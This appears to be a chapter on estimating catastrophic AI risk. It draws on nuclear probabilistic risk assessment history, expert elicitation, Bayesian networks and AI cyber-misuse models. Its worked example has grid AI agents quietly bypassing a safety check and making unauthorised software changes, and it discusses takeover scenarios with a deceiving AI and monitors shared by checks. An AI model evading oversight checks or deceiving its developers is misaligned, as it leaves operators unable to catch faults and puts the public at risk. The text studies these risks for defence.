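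Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised an objection in July 2025 that matters more for scenario writing. He pointed out that the AI in the story gains extraordinary powers of attack while human defences barely improve, when the same advances should have given people much better protection against engineered diseases and hacking by 2030. British planners made a comparable mistake when they assumed that nobody would try to stop an influenza pandemic. A possible reply is that people in the story depend on the AI to build and run their defences. A second version with independent defences would show how much the outcome depends on that assumption.

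The two endings also share a mechanism, in which a single company builds a system that deceives it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues published in January 2025, describes a different mechanism. Companies and governments replace people with AI one job at a time, each time for sensible reasons, until institutions no longer need human workers, voters or soldiers and stop serving human interests. No system has to deceive anybody or seize power. A monitor that caught every lie Agent-4 told would not prevent this. The two scenarios therefore call for different precautions, and by that test they belong in the same set.

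Most work on such scenarios is still qualitative. Jackson and colleagues find that scenarios for catastrophic AI risk have become more sophisticated, but that few methods exist for assigning them probabilities or comparing their importance. Decision-makers can therefore use the scenarios to look for missing safeguards, but not yet to decide how much each safeguard is worth.

### Three paths to the blackout

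The regulator in the running example asks its own staff, two grid engineers and a security specialist from outside the industry to write separate accounts of how the blackout could happen. After merging those that the same precaution would stop, it keeps three:

1. An agent makes a mistake in an update, testing misses it, and engineers do not reverse it before the region loses power.
2. Criminals take control of the agents at many utilities through a shared supplier and use them to cut off the region.
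3. Agents find that a safety check slows their work and quietly bypass it, so that the check is missing when a storm strikes the grid.

Nearly all of the regulator's evidence concerns the first path. The twelve precursors were faults that agents introduced and people reported, so they are weak evidence about attacks and even weaker evidence about changes that agents conceal. The estimate of one blackout every 23 years therefore applies mostly to the first path.

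The regulator also lists the scenarios it has left out. In one, utilities respond to a scare by switching off all their agents on the same day, and a blackout follows because too few employees still know how to do the work.

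## Calculating the chance of a chain of failures

The regulator knows of three paths to a blackout but has a probability for only the first. Nuclear engineers had the same difficulty with reactor meltdowns. They responded with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which uses the ways a system's parts can fail in combination to calculate how often the whole system fails.

The first full-scale assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (report number WASH-1400). It is still the best case for judging the method, because critics examined it closely and an accident soon tested some of its results.

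### The guesses it replaced

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government research centre, published WASH-740, which estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to say how unlikely such an accident was, but nobody knew how to calculate the probability. It polled experts and settled on about one in a million per reactor-year. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, notes that the AEC admitted nobody would ever know the exact figure. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, some experts refused to give a figure because doing so would support the idea that anyone could know it.

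Congress asked for an update in 1964. Reactors had grown, so the new worst case was worse, with perhaps 45,000 deaths, and the AEC again looked for a probability that would put the figure in context. A contractor had very little operating data and concluded only that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would still allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, based partly on judgement and partly on failure data, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. At the lowest probability, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between major accidents. The AEC's staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

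At first the AEC didn't need to estimate the probability of a disaster, because it expected the containment building around a reactor to hold in any radioactivity that escaped. In 1966 its advisers realised that the molten core of a large reactor might breach the containment. The AEC could then argue only that a disaster was improbable, not that it was impossible, and for that it needed an estimate of the probability.

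Experts disagreed widely about the chance that an emergency shutdown would fail. In a shutdown, control rods move into the reactor and stop the chain reaction. In 1969 a consultant, E. P. Epler, estimated that this would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. Each plant had a disturbance that called for a shutdown about once a year, so at that rate 1,000 reactors would average one failure a year. The AEC's staff also used one in 1,000. General Electric, which built reactors, put the figure at 2.4 × 10^−15, or about one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

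A number that small is easy to reach. Multiplying the chances of five failures, each one in 1,000, gives 10^−15, but that answer is right only if the failures are independent. Epler had allowed for a single cause, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, that disables several parts at once. Such a defect had disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

### Event trees and fault trees

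An *event tree* starts from one disturbance and branches at each safeguard that may work or fail. To find how often a branch ends in an accident, the analyst multiplies along it:

accident frequency = frequency of the disturbance × P(first safeguard fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed) × …

The first term is a rate, such as disturbances per reactor-year, and the others are probabilities.

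For the utilities, suppose the disturbance is an unauthorised change, where an agent alters software without permission, perhaps to switch off a safety check that slows its work. Suppose this happens 0.05 times per utility-year, or once in 20 years at each utility. An automatic check has a 0.1 chance of missing the change. A human operator then reviews the change and also has a 0.1 chance of missing it. If both miss it, there is a 0.02 chance that the fault cascades into a multi-day regional blackout, for example because a storm arrives before anyone notices.

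0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.00001

The result is 1 in 100,000 per utility-year, or one blackout in 500 years across all 200 utilities. It covers only this path, which is one reason it is so far below the 2.2 in 10,000 estimated from the precursors.

Engineers can test some safeguards to measure how often they fail. For others, they draw a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from one failure and works back to the combinations of causes that produce it. Engineers at Bell Labs devised the method in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. Two kinds of junction, called gates, connect the causes.

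An AND gate needs every cause beneath it. If coolant flows through two pipes side by side, the flow stops only when the valves in both pipes close:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

When the two failures are independent, this is simply P(A) × P(B). An OR gate needs only one of its causes. If two valves sit one behind the other in the same pipe, closing either stops the flow:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

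The last term is negligible when both probabilities are small, so analysts usually just add.

A reactor's fault trees contain too many routes to failure to examine one by one, so analysts reduce the trees to *minimal cut sets*. A cut set is a combination of basic failures that is enough to cause the failure at the top of the tree. It is minimal if, with any one of those failures removed, the rest would not be enough. When the basic failures are rare and independent, analysts can estimate the chance of the top failure by multiplying the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adding up the results.

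A bad change gets through at a utility with two checks only if both fail. The automatic check misses it if the check's AI model misjudges the change or if someone has turned the check off. The operator misses it if the AI model that summarises changes for review misjudges it or if the operator approves the change without reading it. The fault tree therefore has an AND gate above two OR gates. It has four minimal cut sets, each pairing a cause from the first check with a cause from the second, so no single fault can make both checks fail.

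### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose that the automatic check and the operator's summary rely on the same AI model. One misjudgement by the model can defeat both checks, so that misjudgement is a minimal cut set on its own. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Bartel's example is two pumps that fail because of the same incorrect maintenance.

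In the event tree, only one number has to change. Suppose that once the automatic check has missed a change, the operator misses it half the time instead of one time in ten:

0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.00005

The result is 5 blackouts per 100,000 utility-years, or one a century across the fleet. The table shows how often the unauthorised changes lead to each possible outcome, in events per utility-year.

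| What happens to the change | Independent checks | Checks that share a model |
|---|---|---|
| The automatic check stops it | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| The operator stops it | 0.0045 | 0.0025 |
| Both miss it, but no blackout follows | 0.00049 | 0.00245 |
| Both miss it and a blackout follows | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |

The regulator could not tell from experience so far which column is right. Over 400 utility-years, both columns predict about 20 unauthorised changes, of which the automatic check should miss two. Of those two, the operators should miss an average of 0.2 if the checks are independent and one if they share a model, so a count of zero or one would fit either column. A trial would show sooner which is right. Engineers could give operators a few hundred bad changes that the automatic check has already passed and count how many the operators stop.

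### What the Reactor Safety Study found

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the study. (He is not the Rasmussen whose scheme sorts hazards by how often accidents happen.) Hanauer, who helped him plan it, asked himself, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Some of the AEC's leaders mainly hoped to bury WASH-740. They approved the full study in May 1973, after Rasmussen, who had done little fault-tree work by then, gave them a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects.

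The study took 70 person-years and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen's team analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and extended the results to the 100 reactors that the industry expected to be running by about 1980. The August 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year. For 100 reactors, that is about one melt every 170 years, far more often than the AEC had expected. The team also found that most core melts would do much less harm than WASH-740 had suggested.

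The main causes were also a surprise. Designers had prepared mainly for the sudden break of a large pipe, but small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk. Bartel explains that after a large break, the pressure in the reactor drops quickly, and automatic systems can flood the core with high-volume, low-pressure pumps. A small leak leaves the pressure high, so the plant needs different pumps and more depends on what the operators do.

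One of the team's estimates depended heavily on a judgement about shared causes. Surry had three backup pumps to feed water to its steam generators. Each had a pair of valves that workers might leave closed by mistake after a monthly test, and the team put the chance of this at 1 in 100 for each pair. It also gave inspectors two chances in three of noticing the error. If the three mistakes were independent, the chance of losing all three pumps this way would be about 3 in 10 million. The team assumed that a worker who makes the mistake once is likely to repeat it, and estimated 3 in 100,000. In a review of the draft, the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) objected that the third pump looked different and had a different test procedure, and estimated 3 in a million. The highest of these three figures is 100 times the lowest, although all three use the same error rate for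 a single pump.

The final version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) included an Executive Summary for the public that did lasting harm to the study's reputation. The summary compared a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident, 1 in 5 billion, with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles and 1 in 2 million for lightning. The road and lightning figures came from counted deaths, while the nuclear figure came from a model. The comparison also covered only deaths soon after an accident, leaving out later cancers. The team estimated that the accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five.

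### The Lewis review and the regulator's retreat

Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, responded by appointing seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group's advice later led to the precursor programme.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They illustrated its appeal with an accident that requires three independent failures, each with a 1 in 100 chance. The accident has a one in a million chance, which is too small to measure. But in 10,000 trials, engineers would see each failure about 100 times and could learn from them.

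The reviewers were much more critical of the numbers. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that its error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, poor statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures. They concluded that an error factor of five was too small, but did not have time to work out a better one.

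Their angriest passage concerns the chance that three neighbouring control rods all fail to enter the reactor. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

(10^−4)^3 = 10^−12

If one failure in every 100 has a cause that disables all three, the chance is

0.01 × 10^−4 = 10^−6

Rasmussen's team did not know which assumption was closer to the truth, so it multiplied the two answers and took the square root, which gave 10^−9. An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10^−7, roughly 500 times higher, and the team had no good reason to prefer either kind of average. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," the reviewers wrote. Under the second assumption, adding spare parts can also reduce the risk only so far. If 1% of failures disable every rod, a fourth or fifth rod cannot bring the chance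 of total failure below one in a million.

Lewis and his colleagues preferred an estimate that the NRC's staff had made from experience. The staff counted one broken shutdown system, discovered during a test in West Germany, in 659 reactor-years, a rate of 0.0015 per reactor-year. If plants test the system monthly, a fault lasts about two weeks on average before a test reveals it, so the chance that the system is broken when a plant needs it is 0.0015 × 2/52, or about 6 in 100,000. This is four to five times the study's own estimate, about 17 times lower than the one in 1,000 that the AEC's staff had used in 1969, and 25 billion times higher than General Electric's figure.

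The power industry's research institute, EPRI, defended the study, saying that the average estimate was probably 12 times too high and could be at most about four times too low. But EPRI also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, which supported the critics. Lewis agreed with an interviewer, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

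On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress the commission's response. The NRC rejected the study only in part, although *The New York Times* reported that the agency had revoked its support. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary, declared the estimate of the overall risk unreliable, and told its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. But it allowed staff to rank accident sequences and compare alternative designs if they took the criticisms into account, and it supported wider use of the method where the data were good enough.

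### What Three Mile Island confirmed

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, part of the core melted in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began when pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped. The reactor shut down, but the backup pumps delivered no water at first because of what Bartel describes as an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, then stuck open. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and the operators, misled by their instruments, turned off pumps that were needed to cool the core.

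The accident confirmed the study's ranking of dangers. A small leak and human error had destroyed the reactor, and Rasmussen's team had placed both among the main contributors to risk in a draft published more than four years earlier. Six months before the accident, Lewis and his colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. The accident also fitted the study's prediction that the containment would hold after severe core damage, since no significant dose of radiation reached the public. A maintenance error had cut off the backup water supply, which makes the team's pessimism about Surry's pumps look more reasonable than the AEC's reviewers had thought, though one case cannot show which figure was right.

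The accident at Three Mile Island did not confirm the study's description of how an accident would unfold. Nobody on the team had written down a sequence in which operators misread an instrument and shut off the pumps they needed. The team's trees described Surry, whose steam generators differed from those at Three Mile Island, so engineers could not have traced this accident through them directly. The accident also did not support the figure of 1 in 17,000. A single accident is weak evidence about such a rate, and this one came sooner than the figure suggested, after only a few hundred reactor-years of American commercial operation. The criticisms of the error bounds and of the comparison with lightning still applied.

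### The fire that the trees left out

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already exposed a path to failure that the analysts treated too lightly. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff had warned in their November 1974 review that a fire in a place such as a cable room might make several systems fail together, and they saw no sign that Rasmussen's team had considered this. On 22 March 1975, a worker at Browns Ferry using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the material around the plant's cables.

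The fire burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. The reactor's designers had counted on separate safety systems to back one another up, but some of the cables ran closer together than the rules allowed. At the worst moment, the operators had no control of any of the 11 relief valves, and their only source of cooling water was a pump meant for another job and too small to cool the reactor for long. They repaired the valves in time. Lewis and his colleagues credited the operators' improvisation with saving the reactor, and pointed out that event trees make little allowance for such skill, which makes some estimates too pessimistic.

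Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to the final report, which Bartel calls the first probabilistic assessment of a reactor fire. It put the chance that the fire would have melted the core at about 1 in 300. The reviewers refused to endorse this figure or any alternative, because the calculation treated events with a known cause as if they were random. For example, the last four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours. The team used a standard formula for random breakdowns, in which the chance of failure by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), and set *T* to five and a half hours. That implies a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. But the valves ran on compressed air and stopped when their shared tank ran out. The reviewers noted that by the same reasoning, a car that has just covered 250 miles on a full tank would have roughly one chance in seven of covering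 500 miles on the next tank.

Even after this addition, the study did not present fire as an important way for an accident to begin. Lewis and his colleagues doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes contributed almost nothing to the overall risk. Engineers later developed proper fire assessments, with computer models of how a fire spreads and what it damages, and nuclear plants now use them in their fire protection. The trees could have covered fire from the start, but someone had to think of the branch and take it seriously. The AEC's staff had warned in 1974 that the result of such a study is "only as good as human imagination has permitted". The reviewers added that no tree can be complete. At best, analysts can give good reasons to believe that the paths they left out add little to the risk.

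### Ranking weaknesses and comparing designs

The NRC's instructions of January 1979 are still a good guide to the method's uses. To estimate the total risk, an analyst needs every path and every number to be roughly right, but finding the weakest point in a plant takes much less complete and accurate information.

At Surry, for example, the team noticed that if two valves failed, water at full reactor pressure could enter pipes designed for much lower pressure. It estimated the frequency of a core melt by this route at 4 in a million per reactor-year. The AEC's staff thought this was far too high and gave detailed reasons. The problem had still received attention by 1978 at the reactors that shared it, and this did not depend on settling the disagreement about the figure. The study also drew attention to the danger of a plant losing all its electrical power, but the NRC did not issue a rule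 on this until 1988.

Comparisons between designs can be even more reliable, because an error that affects both designs equally cancels out. Many reactors of Peach Bottom's type lacked a device that automatically stops certain pumps when the control rods fail to enter the core. In the study's calculations, the device made a core melt after such a failure ten times less likely. If these failures are five times as common as the team thought, the risk is five times higher with or without the device, so the device still reduces it tenfold.

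The regulator can use its event tree in the same way. Suppose it requires the utilities to run the operator's summary on a different AI model from the automatic check, and the two then fail independently. The calculated risk on this path falls from 5 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. If unauthorised changes are ten times as common as the regulator assumed, both figures rise tenfold, and the new arrangement still has a fifth of the old one's risk on this path. An error in the 0.02 chance of a cascade would also change both figures by the same factor.

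The advantage depends on how often the operator misses a change that the automatic check has already missed. If a second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first, perhaps because both learned from similar data, the improvement will be smaller. The operator's miss rate is therefore the first number to test, even though the frequency of unauthorised changes matters more for the total. The fivefold reduction applies only to unauthorised changes, so the regulator needs a separate tree for criminals who take control of the agents through a shared supplier.

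## Obtaining numbers from experts when there are no failure data

The regulator multiplies four numbers in its event tree, and trials can measure some of them. For example, engineers can feed bad changes to the automatic check and count how many it misses. But nobody can run a trial on a working grid to measure the last number, the 0.02 chance that a missed change cascades into a multi-day regional blackout. The total risk is proportional to that number, so the regulator has to ask people who know the grid to estimate it.

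### Why a generator has a failure rate and an AI agent mostly does not

Suppose nuclear plants test 200 emergency diesel generators of one design by starting each one once a month, and 12 of the 2,400 starts in a year fail. The failure rate is 0.5% per start. An engineer can use that figure in another plant's fault trees the next year, because the generators, the fuel and the test will be much the same.

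Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why this approach does not carry over to AI. Engineers can divide a power system into generators, lines and breakers, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with their own failure rates. Its decision rules can change with every new release, and a capable system may fail in ways its designers did not foresee. Touzet and colleagues trace the difficulty to how developers make these systems. Engineers have a blueprint for a pump, but an AI model's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers that an automatic procedure has fitted to data, and developers cannot tell from those numbers what the model will do.

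An assessor can still measure how often one version of an agent fails at one task, but the result may not hold for other versions, tasks or conditions. Two rates of unsanctioned conduct in tests of Anthropic's models differed by a factor of nearly 10,000, partly because the testers used different tasks and conditions.

### How to ask

Structured expert elicitation is a procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists while limiting common errors of judgement. The nuclear industry has used it for decades. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 study of five reactors replaced some of the Reactor Safety Study's informal guesses with the judgements of trained panels.

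The first step is to define the quantity precisely, so that experts who disagree are disagreeing about the same event. If asked "How likely is a cascade?", one expert may picture a brief local outage and another a regional blackout. The regulator could instead ask: "An agent has altered protective software at one utility, and both checks have missed it. What is the chance that a million customers lose power for at least three days as a result?"

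Training comes next, because most people are overconfident. When they give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, the answer falls outside it much more than 10% of the time. Practice questions with prompt feedback reduce overconfidence but do not remove it.

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts then see one another's answers, discuss their reasons, and revise their own figures in private. Revising in private lets them learn from the discussion with less pressure to agree with the most senior person present. In another protocol, SHELF, a facilitator helps the group agree on a single probability distribution.

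None of this reveals which experts are any good. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method that scores them on "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and one that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three values mark off four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If *s* is the share of answers that actually falls in an interval, *p* is the share that should, and *N* is the number of questions, the analyst calculates

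2*N* × the sum over the four intervals of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

and looks up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the expert's calibration score. Take 20 seed questions. An expert whose ranges miss four of the answers, two on each side, scores 0.62 if the rest divide evenly around the middle values. An expert whose ranges miss ten, five on each side, scores 0.00014.

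The analyst multiplies the calibration score by a second score that is higher for narrower ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well by giving uselessly wide ones. The product is the expert's weight. Calibration scores usually vary far more than the scores for narrowness, so a badly overconfident expert has almost no influence. When Cooke and Abigail Colson tested the method on seed questions they had held back, the weighted combinations usually did better than equal weighting. However, seed questions have to resemble the real one, because someone who is good at estimating the length of ordinary power cuts may have no special insight into regional blackouts.

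### Three experts and two averages

The regulator asks three experts about the cascade, and they answer 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2. For checks that share an AI model, the rest of the tree comes to 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.0025 per utility-year.

| Figure used for the cascade | Chance of a cascade | Blackouts per 100,000 utility-years |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| Middle estimate | 0.02 | 5 |
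| Highest estimate | 0.2 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.02 | 5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.074 | 18.5 |

The geometric mean, the cube root of the three estimates multiplied together, leaves the result at 5 in 100,000, or one blackout a century across the fleet. The arithmetic mean raises it to 18.5 in 100,000, or one every 27 years. The choice of average makes an almost fourfold difference to the result from the same three estimates.

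If the regulator believes that one of the experts is right but cannot tell which, the arithmetic mean is correct. There is then a one-in-three chance that the true figure is 0.2, which alone contributes 0.067 of the 0.074. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three estimates are imperfect readings of one figure, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Even then, it gives a middle value and understates the average loss, because a tenfold error upwards adds more than a tenfold error downwards removes. The arithmetic mean is therefore the better default for a decision about expected cost. Lewis and his colleagues criticised the Reactor Safety Study for using a geometric mean in its control-rod estimate.

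The arithmetic mean also has a weakness: one alarmed expert can determine the answer. Weighting the experts by calibration reduces this problem but may not remove it. If poor calibration cut the third expert's weight to one tenth and the other two shared the rest equally, the average would be about 0.03, and two-thirds of it would still come from the third expert.

The regulator should publish all three estimates and find out why they differ. Perhaps the third expert was thinking of a heatwave, when the grid has little spare capacity, and the first was thinking of an ordinary day. If so, they may agree about how the grid behaves in each condition. The regulator can ask the experts about each one separately and use weather and demand records to find out how often each occurs.

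### Methods designed for AI

Researchers have begun to adapt these techniques to AI, and they differ in how precise they expect the experts to be. Wisakanto and colleagues ask for bands. Their framework, PRA for AI, comes as a workbook that takes assessors through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and its means of acting on the world. Assessors trace how each could lead to harm, write down their evidence and assumptions, and choose a band for likelihood and another for severity. They do not try to give exact probabilities, which would need the kind of data that insurers have. The workbook then gathers the results into a report card. For likelihood, the framework suggests the formula

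P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

Bands avoid false precision, but they also hide important differences. If each band covered a factor of ten, the regulator's two averages would fall into neighbouring bands. Putting the two checks on different AI models cuts the risk on this path from 5 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, but the band might not change. Bands are therefore better for a first survey of many risks than for choosing between safeguards.

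Murray and colleagues want numbers that can support a claim such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year". Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the risk.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert could estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world without AI assistance, using past cases where possible.
4. Choose measures of AI ability, such as scores on standard tests.
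5. Ask experts how each quantity would change as the scores rise.
6. Combine the answers by computer simulation.

For misuse, the second step usually produces the formula

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In the fifth step, experts consider a test problem and imagine an AI system that can reliably solve it but nothing harder. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that system would be to write a certain kind of malware. Repeating this for about five problems of increasing difficulty gives a curve relating test score to risk, which an assessor can use to estimate the risk from a new AI system without assembling the experts again. The curve's accuracy depends on how well test scores predict a system's usefulness for the crime, which nobody has measured.

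In the simulation, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Every expert gets equal weight regardless of skill, as in an arithmetic mean. Keeping each expert's answers together matters because someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next.

The team also tested its review process by secretly altering three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer and three changes.

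### What the cyber models found

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They measured AI ability with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine accepted.

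The nine experts worked on only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, which meant 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists.

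In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected yearly damage, most of all for amateur phishing. A system that could solve every problem in both test sets raised it further. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. In some scenarios AI brought in more attackers, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which removed some very high values and lowered the average. At least part of the fall is therefore an artefact of the estimation.

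The experts and the language model can be compared only on the small-company ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the experts' answers was in some cases more than ten times as large as the model's. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. The experts also made mistakes. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They publish the figures so that critics can identify which estimate they disagree with, which is hard when the estimates are words like "significant".

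### Networks that update

The ransomware model and the others like it are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which arrows connect uncertain quantities to the ones they influence. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depends on the quantities pointing to it, so evidence about one changes the estimates for others.

Suppose the regulator has moved the operator's summary to a second AI model and thinks there is a 50% chance that the two models share a weakness. Operators would miss half of the bad changes that the automatic check has passed if the models share a weakness, and one in ten if they don't. In a trial with ten such changes, the operators miss four. That result is about 18 times as likely with a shared weakness as without one, so its probability rises from 50% to 95%. The network then raises the estimated risk of every path on which both checks have to fail.

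*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to decide when an AI system has become too dangerous. Most developers' thresholds describe an ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help, but not how likely harm would be. A network could combine test results, reports of attacks and expert estimates into a probability that can be compared with a limit. The expert's opinion is treated as an imaginary sample, which real data gradually outweigh. For example, an estimate of 2% with a weight of 50 counts as one event in 50 cases. If four events then occur in 50 real cases, the combined estimate is five in 100, or 5%.

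Jackson and colleagues use phishing to show how an analyst would choose the quantities, but they do not propose a definitive threshold. Large networks also need many probabilities. A yes-or-no quantity with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024, and experts would have to supply most of them. The arrows cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. Even after calculating a probability, people must still decide how much risk society should accept.

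### Independence, coverage and validation

In 2026, Jackson and colleagues also published the open questions from a workshop of 22 specialists in AI and risk. One concerns whether the quantities in a risk model are independent of each other. A model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might rise and fall together, but most current models treat all the quantities as independent. This is seldom realistic. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

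An election forecast shows how much the assumption of independence can matter. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal recalls that in 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump an even chance of surviving each of six stages, and multiplied those chances together to get about 2%. But a candidate with enough support to survive the early stages is likely to survive the later ones too. If a single unknown fact had decided all six stages, Trump's chance would have been 50%.

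Murray and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking for the chance of each step given that the one before it succeeded. They do not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. Modelling every such link would require more estimates from the same few experts, and the errors in those estimates could outweigh the benefit.

Another difficulty is that the calculated total risk includes only the scenarios somebody chose to model, so it is closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate. A regulator can use it to rank safeguards, but a total just below the legal limit does not show that a system is safe.

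The workshop did not settle what would count as validating a model of a catastrophe that has never happened. Researchers can compare flood models with flood records, but a similar test of this kind of model would require the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. They can still check parts of the model. In an uplift study, for instance, novices attempt a task with and without an AI system, and researchers compare the difference in results with what the experts predicted for that step. Analysts can also vary each input to see whether the ranking of safeguards changes. A stable ranking is reassuring, but it does not show that the model is right.

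Using language models as experts adds circularity, because they would be estimating the danger of systems much like themselves. The participants were also unsure whether superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, could replace specialists on technical questions. The largest comparison of the two groups on catastrophic risk took place in 2022.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

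The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists to estimate the chances of various catastrophes. They made forecasts alone, then in teams, and then read and challenged the arguments of other teams. The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
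|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of argument did little to close the gap. The organisers reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although participants could earn money by persuading others. In a follow-up project, the institute brought together people worried about AI and sceptics. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median probability for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Much of the remaining disagreement was about how the world works, such as how quickly societies change, and no single fact about AI was likely to resolve it.

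The form of a question can affect the estimate even more than who answers it. The institute also surveyed 912 American college graduates, whose median probability for extinction by AI was 2% when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and gave their answers as "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to give answers close to numbers one has just seen or normally uses. The lightning example may have lowered the answers, but the percentage format may equally have raised them, since people seldom use percentages for chances below 1%. Most of these respondents evidently had no stable probability in mind.

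By 2025 some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. AI systems did so in July of that year. Across this question and three on standard AI tests, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

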